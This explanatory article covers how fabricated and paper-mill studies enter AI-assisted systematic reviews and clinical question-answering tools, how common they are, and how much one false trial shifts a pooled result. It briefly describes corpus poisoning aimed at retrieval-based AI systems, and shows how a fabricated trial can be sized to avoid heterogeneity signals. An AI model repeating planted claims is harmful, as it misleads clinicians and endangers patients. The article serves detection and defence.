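# Poisoned Scientific Literature and AI-Assisted Evidence Synthesis: How to Find False Studies and Limit Their Effect

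## How false studies reach AI-written evidence summaries

Evidence synthesis combines the findings of many studies to answer one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Its most rigorous form is the systematic review, in which a team searches for all the studies on a question by a stated method, appraises each one and combines their findings. Most clinical guidelines, from blood-pressure targets to vaccination schedules, are based on systematic reviews (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, 2026).

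Evidence synthesis depends on each study having taken place roughly as reported. Some authors report trials that nobody ran, or patients who did not exist, and a review team that accepts such a paper as genuine averages its numbers in with the real ones. Large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, worsen the problem by making convincing fake manuscripts easy to produce. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge described this danger as a rising tide of "poisoned literature". Review teams, and clinicians who want an answer during a consultation, also now use these models for much of their reading, so a false paper can influence a treatment decision before any person has looked at it closely.

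### What AI does at each step of a systematic review

Suppose a team wants to know whether an imaginary drug, X, prevents delirium (sudden confusion) in older people after hip surgery. The team first writes a protocol that specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes, which a chatbot can draft. Cochrane, an international network best known for systematic reviews, points its authors to RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), guidance that sorts uses of AI into five ratings, from acceptable to not acceptable. According to the extract that Cochrane reproduces, which describes tools as of February 2026, a person must check everything a chatbot drafts at this stage.

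Reviewers next search for studies, often with a librarian's help. They write a long query of terms joined by AND and OR and run it in several databases. Nested Knowledge and TrialMind can draft the query. Other tools, such as Elicit, Undermind and Asta Find Papers, find papers from a plain-language request. RAISE accepts these tools for exploring the literature but advises against using them for the formal search. One reason is that they miss relevant studies. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a running summary of published evaluations, reports that Elicit found a smaller share of the relevant studies than completed reviews had, and that its results varied when researchers repeated a search. If a search misses genuine trials, any false trial it finds also makes up a larger share of the results.

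The team then screens the results. It reads thousands of titles and abstracts, then the full text of the studies that remain, and keeps those that fit the protocol. Researchers have tested AI on this step more than on any other. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues) collected 222 evaluations, of which 62% covered title and abstract screening and 26% covered data extraction. All five established tools compared in *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) use AI for screening: Covidence, DistillerSR, Nested Knowledge, TrialMind and otto-SR.

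Data extraction means copying numbers out of each included study, such as how many patients and events there were in each group. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research in which about 15% of the items people extracted contained errors, most of them minor. All five tools also offer AI extraction, although Covidence does so only for certain fields. Language models make their own kinds of mistakes. Lin and Yeh list some for their pipeline, such as reading the wrong table or confusing data for everyone randomised with data for only those who kept to the treatment.

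Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct could have distorted the result. For randomised trials they usually use a standard form called RoB 2. otto-SR completes such assessments automatically, and so does a newer feature of Nested Knowledge. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, Nested Knowledge's reading of RAISE, says that AI appraisal should supplement human judgement and that the review team should test it within the review because the risk of invented content is high.

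If the studies are similar enough, a meta-analysis averages their results into a pooled effect, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Most developers leave this arithmetic to ordinary statistical code. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that runs a meta-analysis from protocol to report, uses language-model agents to read studies and extract data, and conventional programs to do the calculations. Nested Knowledge reads the RAISE guidance as ruling out having a language model combine results across studies itself. Thomas and Hair, who presented the guidance in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, explained that "Summarisation is not synthesis". A model can merge ten abstracts into one fluent paragraph without anyone having checked whether the results are similar enough to combine.

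Finally, the team uses a system called GRADE to rate how certain the body of evidence is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and is rated down for risk of bias, results that disagree, patients or treatments that differ from those in the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Lin and Yeh's pipeline, meta-pipe, drafts these ratings for a person to finalise, which none of the five tools they compared did. A guideline panel then weighs the pooled effect and its certainty against harms and costs, and writes a recommendation.

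Automation is appealing because a review usually takes about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks, according to Lin and Yeh. They estimate that a small review run through meta-pipe costs $15 to $30 in model fees, but they have not yet published data on its accuracy. In a joint statement, Cochrane and three partner organisations allow AI under conditions and ask authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, from study eligibility to GRADE ratings (Flemyng, 2025). Cochrane is also trialling two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in real reviews, and expected findings in late 2026 (Cochrane, 2026). For this trial, it excluded tools that carry out several tasks in a row without human oversight, but such tools exist and reviewers outside Cochrane are free to use them.

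### Answers in seconds

Clinicians increasingly ask AI services questions instead of reading reviews. The best-documented service is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified US health professionals. According to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, a physician types a question in ordinary language and receives a written answer with references within seconds. OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* explains that software first searches a large collection for documents that match the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes its answer from them.

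Use of OpenEvidence has grown very quickly. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports figures from a *JAMA* study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, three of whom work for OpenEvidence. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians sent the service about 271 million questions. A third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, where a false trial does harm. Questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% of the total in some specialties to 88% in emergency medicine, so many of the people asking were poorly placed to notice an implausible result. Pennic's *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (2026) reports that the company began offering the service inside any electronic health record in December 2026.

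The answer may look like a short systematic review, but it has no protocol, no list of the papers the system left out, and no reasons for leaving them out. The clinician can check the few papers it cites but little else, whereas a reader of a published review who distrusts one trial can find it among the included studies and work out which conclusions depend on it.

Competing products such as UpToDate Expert AI and Dyna AI, both listed by aiformedical, answer instead from reference works that clinical editors maintain. Having editors review new papers first should help keep false studies out of the answers if the editors are suspicious enough, but they rely on published trials too.

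In July 2026 OpenEvidence added quality ratings for the literature, based on the GRADE framework (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The ratings may well help clinicians tell strong study designs from weak ones, but GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating don't include the possibility that a trial never took place.

### Where false studies come from

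A paper mill is a business that mass-produces fake or worthless manuscripts and sells their authorship. The BMJ's *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026) describes these manuscripts as engineered to resemble legitimate articles, frequently with fabricated, manipulated or duplicated data and images. Often neither the mill nor the customer cares what the paper concludes, because the mill wants the fee and the customer wants a publication.

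Predatory journals also make money by charging authors to publish, but they provide no real peer review or editing. A paper in one is not necessarily false, since an inexperienced researcher may publish honest work there, but nobody competent has checked it.

A fabricated trial is a randomised trial in which someone invented some or all of the data, usually to advance a career, win a grant or get a sponsor's money. It can appear in a respected journal. Reviewers of treatments rely on randomised trials more than on other designs, so one fabricated trial can do more harm than many paper-mill articles on obscure laboratory questions.

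The makers of planted material aim instead to change what an AI system tells people. They place false text where the system will learn from it or retrieve it, a practice known as corpus poisoning. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which someone adds documents written to match particular queries, so that the system retrieves them and gives the answer the attacker wants. A planted document need not get past a journal, since a preprint or web page may be enough. Researchers have also planted material as a test, as with the invented disease bixonimania.

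These categories overlap because some describe motives and others describe where a study is published. A paper mill can sell a fabricated trial to a doctor who publishes it in a predatory journal, and someone planting false material can use the same journal as an easy way into the literature. The distinctions still matter for detection. A mill reuses text and images, so comparing many papers can expose it. When an investigator invents a single trial, there are no related papers to compare, so the reviewer has to examine that trial's numbers closely.

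Honest errors are a separate class from fraud, but they can make a published result just as wrong. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* gives examples of errors that would ruin a trial: swapped labels for the drug and placebo groups, a failure of the computerised randomisation service, and a severe mistake in the analysis code. Reviewers should exclude these trials too, so the term "problematic trial" covers both fraud and grave error. A reviewer can then judge a trial unreliable without proving that anyone lied, which is usually far harder.

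### Following one invented trial

In the drug X example, a hospital doctor who needs a publication for promotion makes up a trial of 600 patients. In the invented data, 36 of the 300 patients given the drug became delirious, compared with 72 of the 300 given placebo, so the drug appears to halve the risk, from 24% to 12%. The doctor copies an exemplary description of randomisation and blinding from a real paper, a journal accepts the manuscript, and the databases list it. The false trial can then reach an AI-written answer in three ways.

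**Training data.** Companies train language models on enormous quantities of text, including scientific papers, so that the models reproduce patterns in that text. The false abstract becomes part of the training data, along with any press release, news story or later paper that repeats it. One abstract among billions of documents may have no effect, but repetition makes an effect more likely. If the model does reproduce the claim, a user who asks about delirium may read that drug X halves the risk, with no reference attached, because the model keeps no record linking the claim to the paper. If the journal retracts the paper a year later, the trained model does not change.

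**Retrieval.** A surgeon asks a clinical question-answering tool how to prevent delirium after hip surgery. A false paper's title is almost the same as the question, so the paper ranks high in the search, and the language model writes its answer from the abstract. A surgeon who checks the reference will find a real article containing exactly those numbers. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary on the *JAMA* study from the site iamedicale, relays a warning from the journal's editorial that a citation is not validation. The warning was about misread or misapplied sources, but it applies even more strongly when the source itself is false. This route is the easiest of the three to close, because once the operator deletes the paper from the collection, later searches cannot return it.

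A false study can affect a review by entering the set of included studies. Suppose a review team searches for trials of drug X and finds an invented one. It fits the protocol, so the screening tool correctly keeps it. The extraction tool correctly copies the results, 36 out of 300 in one group and 72 out of 300 in the other. The appraisal finds a low risk of bias because the methods section describes everything a good trial should do. In the meta-analysis, the invented trial outweighs several small genuine ones, and its 600 patients make the pooled effect look more precise, which can prevent a lower GRADE rating. A guideline panel then recommends the drug. Every step followed its own rules, and more accurate extraction would not have kept the invented numbers out.

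A false trial can also pass from one route to another. The finished review that includes it goes into the next model's training data and into the collections that question-answering tools search, where the review is likely to count for more than a single trial would. A tool whose operator has deleted the trial can still retrieve the review and repeat its conclusion. According to the University of Cambridge researchers, most reviews that cite retracted papers remain uncorrected a year after someone has notified their authors.

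### Risk of bias and trustworthiness

The invented trial passed its appraisal because risk-of-bias forms assess a trial as reported. They cover whether the investigators generated the random sequence properly, whether patients and staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, and how many people dropped out. Anyone inventing a trial can supply ideal answers, so it may well get a better rating than an honest trial that reports losing 40 patients.

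A trustworthiness assessment checks whether a study happened as reported and whether its data are genuine. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, argue that the established risk-of-bias tools were not designed to check this and do not appear to do so. With their own tool, a reviewer makes up to 21 checks on a randomised trial, covering post-publication notices, conduct and governance, text and figures, and results. The reviewer then judges whether there are no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns about the trial. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that the tool does not test for fraud, because honest error can rarely be ruled out.

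A trial can pass either assessment and fail the other, and the two kinds of failure call for different responses. A genuine trial in which everybody knew who was taking the drug has a high risk of bias, but it is still evidence. Reviewers can keep it, lower their certainty and check whether better-blinded trials agree. They can't make a similar adjustment for a trial whose patients never existed. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore advise excluding trials that raise serious concerns, and running the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns. They also recommend doing the trustworthiness check before risk-of-bias assessment and data extraction, so that reviewers don't spend time appraising trials they will exclude. In their user testing, the check took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

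That step is easy to leave out of an automated review. Lin and Yeh's March 2026 comparison of tools covers search, screening, extraction, risk of bias, meta-analysis and GRADE, but has no entry for trustworthiness.

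## Estimating how much of the literature is false

Before checking individual studies, a review team needs a rough estimate of the base rate, the share of papers in the field that are false. The base rate helps the team decide how much checking is worthwhile, and it affects how strongly a warning sign suggests that a paper is false. If one in ten honest papers shows a particular sign, then in a field with few fakes, most papers with that sign will be honest.

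Published estimates range from 0.01% of all papers to 40% of the papers on one narrow topic, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some counted retracted papers, some counted papers that resembled known fakes, and some examined every paper in a set.

### Retractions give a minimum

Counting retractions is the easiest method and produces the lowest numbers. *How to fight fake papers*, a review of the problem, cites a finding that journals retracted about 0.01% of the papers published in 2019 because they came from paper mills. Journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year for all reasons, according to Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), Sokolov calls the retraction rate a measure of "cleanup", because publishers can usually document only what they can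 prove. For example, people sell authorship in private conversations, which leave no clear trace in the published paper.

Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, applied the method to evidence synthesis. They took 10,409 retracted paper-mill articles from the public Retraction Watch database and looked for them in the reference lists of 200,000 life-science reviews published between 2013 and 2024. They then read the matching reviews to see which had used a mill article as evidence and which had only mentioned one. Of the 200,000 reviews, 299 (0.15%) had used at least one as evidence. The yearly number rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, perhaps because journals had not yet retracted the newest fakes. Almost a third of the 385 citations appeared after the journal had retracted the article.

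Oncology had the most affected reviews, with 48 of the 299. Oncologists publish many reviews, however, so the risk for any one oncology review may not be unusually high.

The 0.15% is also a share of reviews, but a base rate should be a share of studies. If the average review included 20 studies, the 385 citations would be about 0.01% of all included studies, which is close to the share of 2019 papers that journals retracted as mill products. Both figures leave out fake studies that journals have not retracted.

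*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) merged several expert-compiled lists of suspected paper-mill products into one list of 32,786 papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 that could be matched to a bibliographic database. A team could therefore multiply a retraction rate by about three and a half to estimate the rate of fakes, although this allows only for fakes that somebody has already noticed.

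Retraction rates also differ widely between neighbouring topics. Richardson and colleagues compared several areas of research on RNA, the molecule that carries and regulates genetic instructions. Journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in every area, which suggests that readers scrutinised them about equally. Yet the retraction rate was about 0.1% for CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing and peaked at around 4% for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. A single rate for all of biomedicine would be badly wrong for both groups.

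### Flagging papers that look like fakes

Researchers can also search for papers that share features with known fakes. This finds fakes that journals have missed, but it also flags honest papers, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well researchers correct for those false positives.

Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) published their correction in full in *Fake publications in biomedical science*. Their rule gives a paper one point for each of four features: a corresponding author with a private email address, a hospital affiliation, a country with at least 20 paper-mill retractions, and an institution with few publications. It subtracts points for features such as a highly productive institution, and flags any paper that scores more than two. In a test on 400 known fakes and 400 presumably honest papers, the rule caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the others.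 It flagged 16.3% of 1,000 papers from 2023.

Those flags include both fakes and false alarms. If *p* is the true share of fakes, then:

0.163 = 0.94*p* + 0.115(1 − *p*)

*p* = (0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) ≈ 0.058

The estimate falls from 16.3% to 5.8%, and only about a third of the flagged papers are likely to be fake. The new estimate is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The same calculation gives 9.7% if that rate is 8%, and 1.6% if it is 15%.

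The 11.5% figure is doubtful because Sabel and colleagues took their honest papers from 2000 and 2010, when paper mills were less active. A simpler version of the rule, using only private email and hospital affiliation, wrongly flagged 1% of the papers from 2000 and 8% of those from 2010. If honest papers from 2023 fit the pattern even more often, which seems likely now that hospital doctors in China and India publish so much more, the true share of fakes is below 5.8%. But some of the 2010 papers may themselves have been fake, which would make the estimate too low.

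People often quote flag rates without correcting them. *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts* cites Sabel and colleagues' estimate of up to 28% potential fakes. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), a text classifier built by Scancar, Byrne and colleagues flagged 9.87% of cancer papers. If the true rate were 10%, about 30% of those flags would be false.

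Other investigators look at connections between papers. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer journal articles, which found thousands with unusually high citation counts and few readers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 papers that each had at least one author who claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. A list like this can help a team recognise a suspect study, but it can't be used to estimate a base rate without also knowing how many fakes there are outside the network.

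Counts of suspected papers are even weaker as evidence of growth. Richardson and colleagues estimate that suspected mill products double every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for the literature as a whole. Over a decade, that would multiply the suspected papers about a hundredfold while the literature grew by about 60%. But the lists contain only what volunteers have found, so the 1.5 years is best read as the doubling time of detected fakes. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that greater detection effort could produce a spurious trend.

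### Auditing every paper in a sample

In an audit, investigators choose a set of papers in advance and examine all of them. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) is an audit that began as a review of animal studies of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Hundreds of compounds appeared to work in animals, although doctors have no effective treatment for patients. The team found this implausible, so they dropped the original question and inspected the images in all 608 papers, by eye and with software that detects duplicates.

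They judged 243 papers (40.0%) problematic, in most cases because the authors had used the same picture, or part of it, to represent different experiments. Excluding retractions prompted by the audit, journals had retracted only three of the 608 papers, about 0.5%. A team that relied on retractions would have counted about one-eightieth as many problematic papers as the audit found.

The team investigated this topic because its results looked wrong, so the 40% can't be applied to medicine, or even to animal research, as a whole. Richardson and colleagues cite a much broader audit of more than 20,000 articles, in which 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images and at least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. A duplicated image does not prove that an experiment never happened. Journals allowed corrections to 55 of the 243 papers, though Aquarius and colleagues think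 the problems were too widespread for all of them to be innocent. An image audit can also miss fakes, because someone can invent a table of numbers without reusing a picture.

### Formulaic papers and the effect of AI

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, started from publication counts rather than individual papers. They chose 36 health and biomedical datasets, many of them open to any researcher, and checked whether the number of papers naming each one had grown faster than earlier trends predicted.

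They used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast those for 2023 to 2025 with a standard method called ARIMA. It predicts the change from one year to the next, using the previous change and the error in the previous forecast:

predicted change = φ × (previous change) + θ × (previous forecast error)

Software chooses φ and θ to fit the earlier years. The excess is the actual number of papers minus the forecast, and Spick and colleagues flagged a dataset if its 2025 total was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval. The forecast allows for some continued growth, but it is based on only nine years of counts. In the method's basic form, the predicted growth also usually shrinks with each year ahead, so the method can overstate the excess for a dataset whose use was already rising steadily.

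For nine datasets, the number of papers exceeded the forecast interval. Together, these datasets were used in 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. The number of papers mentioning "genomics", used as a comparison, increased only 1.4-fold, and their titles barely changed.

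This is strong evidence that people began to produce papers from templates, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is fake. The data are usually real, and some of the growth has legitimate causes, such as new releases from UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data. Spick and colleagues also cannot tell a paper mill from many individuals working separately with chatbots.

The excess papers can still mislead a review. Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of variables that have no real connection. About 50 pairs will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, and publishing only those adds 50 false findings based on genuine data. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns that such papers appear in indexed journals, so an ordinary search will probably retrieve them. Anyone reviewing observational studies that use these datasets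 should expect many chance findings. The excess is about half of the nine datasets' 2025 output, but it is not a fabrication rate.

Estimating how much of the increase is due to AI requires some inference. The growth came after chatbots became widely available in late 2022, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But the number of papers using NHANES, a US national health survey, rose above its earlier trend in 2023, while the number using the US register of drug side effects did so in 2024. Spick and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered the datasets at different times. Paper mills were also active well before chatbots. In one group of 2,213 papers linked by shared images, Richardson and colleagues found that the most common publication years were 2019 and 2020.

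Holzwarth, Kobak and colleagues estimated from telltale words that authors had used language models in 77% of the 2025 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, up from 52% for 2024 (reported on a Chinese science news site by 王, 2026, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*). Such methods cannot tell a generated paper from an honest one whose author wanted help with English. Because AI use is so common, signs of it are almost no help in judging whether a study is false. Invented references also rose steeply in 2024, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that paper mills and changes in journal indexing may have contributed.

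The evidence on cost is weaker. Sabel and colleagues say that language models make fake papers cheaper to produce, which is very plausible, since a model can draft in minutes what once took a ghostwriter days. They report that customers pay $1,000 to $25,000 per paper, but these prices do not show how much a mill's own costs have fallen.

### Choosing a rate for one review

A team can start by calculating the share of papers on its topic that journals have retracted. Multiplying that share by 3.5, to allow for suspect papers already identified but not retracted, gives about 0.35% for CRISPR-Cas9 and 14% for long noncoding RNAs at their peak. The estimate is rough because some retractions are for honest error and nobody knows how many fakes remain undetected. The method also works poorly for recent papers, which journals have had little time to retract.

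The team can then compare the result with a flag rate corrected for false alarms, preferably using a false-alarm rate measured on genuine papers of the same period and kind. It should avoid figures for submissions, because editors reject some of the suspect manuscripts. For example, Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* cites an analysis in which 2% to 46% of submissions looked suspect, depending on the journal.

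An audit of randomly chosen papers is the best check, if the team can check a large enough sample. If an audit of 20 papers finds no fakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. For a review of randomised trials, the audit should cover trials, since none of the rates above is specific to them.

### Expected false studies in a review of 40

Suppose a review includes 40 studies. The team uses a low base rate of 2%, a 2022 estimate by the Committee on Publication Ethics and the publishers' association STM, and a high one of 5.8%, from Sabel and colleagues. If the base rate is *p*, the expected number of false studies is 40*p*. The chance that all 40 are genuine is (1 − *p*)^40, so the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − *p*)^40. The table also includes the yearly retraction rate and the rough figure for long noncoding RNAs for comparison.

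| Base rate | Expected false studies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (yearly retractions) | 0.08 | 8% |
| 2% (low) | 0.8 | 55% |
| 5.8% (high) | 2.3 | 91% |
| 14% (long noncoding RNAs, rough) | 5.6 | 99.8% |

Even at the low rate, the review is more likely than not to contain a false study. But the formula assumes independence, meaning that one false study in the review does not make another more likely. That assumption is wrong because mills produce papers in batches on the same topics, and a systematic review collects papers on a single topic.

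Tang and Cai's results show that the citations cluster in certain reviews far more than chance would predict. If the 385 citations had fallen at random among 200,000 reviews of similar length, the expected number of reviews with two or more would be less than one. There were 43, including one with 13. Differences in length probably explain some of this, but hardly all of it.

Clustering changes the forecast even when the average stays the same. If 0.5% of studies are false in nine topics out of ten and 15.5% are false in the tenth, the average is still 2%, but the chance that a 40-study review contains a false study drops from 55% to about 26%. A review of the tenth topic, however, would contain about six false studies on average, compared with 0.2 for a review of any other topic.

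The team may not know which kind of topic it has. If it checks one random study and that study is false, the probability that the topic is the bad kind rises from 10% to about 78%, and the expected share of false studies among the rest rises from 2% to about 12%. The team should then check all the remaining studies. In user tests, the median INSPECT-SR check took 45 minutes. At that rate, the extra checks would take about 29 hours, which is small compared with the roughly 1,100 hours a review usually takes.

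## Calculating what one false study does to a pooled result

A false study can reverse a review's conclusion or leave it unchanged. Its effect depends on its weight in the meta-analysis and how far its result is from those of the genuine studies. A review team can calculate both without knowing whether anyone committed fraud.

### How a meta-analysis weights its trials

Most meta-analyses use inverse-variance weighting. Each trial supplies an estimate, *y*, and a standard error, *SE*, which measures how much *y* would vary by chance if the investigators repeated the trial. The weight of each trial is:

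*w* = 1 / *SE*²

The pooled effect is the weighted average, and its standard error depends only on the total weight:

pooled effect = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √Σ*w*

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pooled effect.

For an event such as death or delirium, *y* is often the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. On the log scale, zero means no effect, and halving and doubling the risk are equally far from zero. If *a* of *n*₁ treated patients and *c* of *n*₂ controls have the event, then:

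*SE*² = 1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*c* − 1/*n*₂

The invented trial of drug X, with 36 cases of delirium among 300 treated patients and 72 among 300 controls, has a standard error of 0.19 and a weight of about 29. A genuine trial with 12 cases in each group of 50 has a weight of about 8. A fabricator can report 600 patients without spending the years that an honest team may need to recruit them.

Adding a false trial moves the pooled effect by this amount:

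shift = (false trial's share of the total weight) × (its result − the pooled result of the genuine trials)

A small standard error increases the first term and a large claimed effect increases the second, so a fabricated trial with both can outweigh several genuine ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a review includes three genuine trials, A, B and C, and one fabricated trial.

| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight |
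|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.20 | 25.0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.25 | 16.0 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.22 | 20.7 |
| Fabricated | −0.80 | 0.20 | 25.0 |

The genuine trials have a total weight of 61.7 and a pooled log risk ratio of −0.049. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.22, so the treatment may have no effect.

The fabricated trial reports a risk ratio of 0.45. It has 29% of the new total weight, and its log risk ratio is 0.75 below the genuine average, so it moves the pooled log risk ratio by 0.29 × −0.75, or about −0.22. The pooled risk ratio becomes 0.77 (0.62 to 0.95). The interval now excludes 1, so the result is statistically significant, although the other three trials found almost no effect.

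This calculation uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials. It estimates the variance of those differences, τ², and changes each weight to 1 / (*SE*² + τ²). Here the usual method gives a τ² of 0.11 and a pooled risk ratio of 0.78 (0.53 to 1.16).

The result is no longer significant, but the estimate has hardly changed, because the fabricated trial still has 26% of the weight. A random-effects model adds the same τ² to every trial's variance, which makes the weights more equal, so a small fabricated trial can gain influence.

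Reviewers can detect the disagreement between the trials with *Q*, the weighted sum of the trials' squared distances from the fixed-effect average. If the trials differed only by chance, *Q* would average 3, one less than the number of trials. Its actual value is 10.2. *I*², the share of the variation beyond what chance would explain, is (10.2 − 3) / 10.2, or about 71%. A careful team would look for the cause and might lower the GRADE certainty rating for inconsistency.

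A fabricator could avoid this by inventing a smaller effect. Suppose the false trial instead reports a log risk ratio of −0.30, a 26% reduction in risk, with a standard error of 0.10. If 24% of the control group became delirious, a trial would need about 1,560 patients to reach that standard error. *Q* falls to 2.5, so *I*² is 0% and both models give the same pooled risk ratio, 0.82 (0.70 to 0.95). The false trial now has 62% of the weight, yet the results of all four trials appear consistent. Low heterogeneity is therefore no evidence that the trials are genuine. High heterogeneity isn't proof of fabrication either, because genuine trials often differ in their patients, doses or follow-up.

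### What happens when researchers remove retracted trials

Several teams have recalculated published meta-analyses after removing the retracted studies they included. The largest such project is VITALITY Study I, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) published in the BMJ as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*.

Xu and colleagues started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found that 847 systematic reviews had pooled data from 312 of them. The reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of these from the reported data, then reran them with the same methods but without the retracted trials.

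| What changed after removal | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the pooled effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

Small meta-analyses changed most. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. Direction also changed more often for harms than for benefits (11.6% versus 8.0%). Harms are usually rarer, so estimates of them are less precise and a single trial can shift them more.

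Some of these changes would have happened even if the retracted trials had been sound. Removing a trial usually widens the confidence interval, and a researcher in women's health points out in The BMJ's *Rapid responses* (2025) that a 16% change in significance might be expected for this reason alone. The researcher is more worried about the changes in direction and size, but removing genuine data can also cause those when the pooled effect is close to zero. In the worked example, dropping trial C from the three genuine trials cuts the log risk ratio by 53%, although the risk ratio only moves from 0.95 to 0.98.

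Xu and colleagues do not report how much the results change when a sound trial of similar size is removed from each meta-analysis, which would be the natural comparison. They do compare trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, and report very similar changes. But the figures for the "other reasons" group, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those the paper gives for benefit outcomes. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is best ignored.

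The 3.9% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Xu and colleagues treated a meta-analysis left with no trials as a special case of a change in both direction and significance. 205 meta-analyses contained only retracted trials, so these may account for most of the 218 in which both changed. Losing all the evidence is serious for a clinician, but it is different from learning that a treatment has the opposite effect.

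Xu and colleagues then found 157 guideline documents that used the 68 reviews containing these 218 meta-analyses. This doesn't mean that 157 recommendations were wrong, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. For example, one of the reviews compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, nausea was more common with droperidol (risk ratio 1.36, 1.05 to 1.77). The three trials left after removing the retracted ones showed no clear difference (0.94, 0.67 to 1.33). A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use this comparison.

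A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2025), by Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues, covered reviews in 25 leading general medical journals. According to a summary by CRESS, the French research centre whose methods team led the work, the team found 50 reviews that had pooled at least one retracted study, and recalculated 166 meta-analyses. Statistical significance changed in 11% of the meta-analyses, and the effect size changed by at least half in 19%. In 14% of the reviews, removing the retracted studies would have changed the clinical interpretation of the findings in the abstract. That last figure is probably the most useful to a clinician, because it reflects a judgement about what the findings mean rather than a numerical threshold.

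The team also reports that 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals. This offers limited reassurance, because a false trial can widen the original interval and make the new estimate more likely to fall inside it. In the worked example, the random-effects interval with the fabricated trial runs from 0.53 to 1.16, and the correct answer, 0.95, is well within that range.

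In *What difference might retractions make?*, Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021) collected 229 meta-analyses that had cited a retracted study and recalculated those that had pooled one. Removing studies retracted for problems with data or results lowered the estimates only slightly, and they judged the overall harm "contained". By contrast, *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites a reanalysis in which removing a retracted study altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses. Both findings can be true, because a small average change can include a minority of large ones. A team working on a single review needs to know whether its own result is in that minority.

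### What retracted trials cannot show about undetected ones

The VITALITY percentages apply to meta-analyses known to contain a retracted trial, so they do not give the share of all meta-analyses that false trials have distorted. The retracted trials are also an unusual group.

*Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues, 2026) examined who wrote the same 1,330 trials. Just six authors, four in anaesthesiology and two in endocrinology and metabolism, had co-authored 290 of them (22%). Investigators had examined these authors' work exhaustively, so even their obscure trials are on the list. In other fields, equally bad trials may have attracted no attention.

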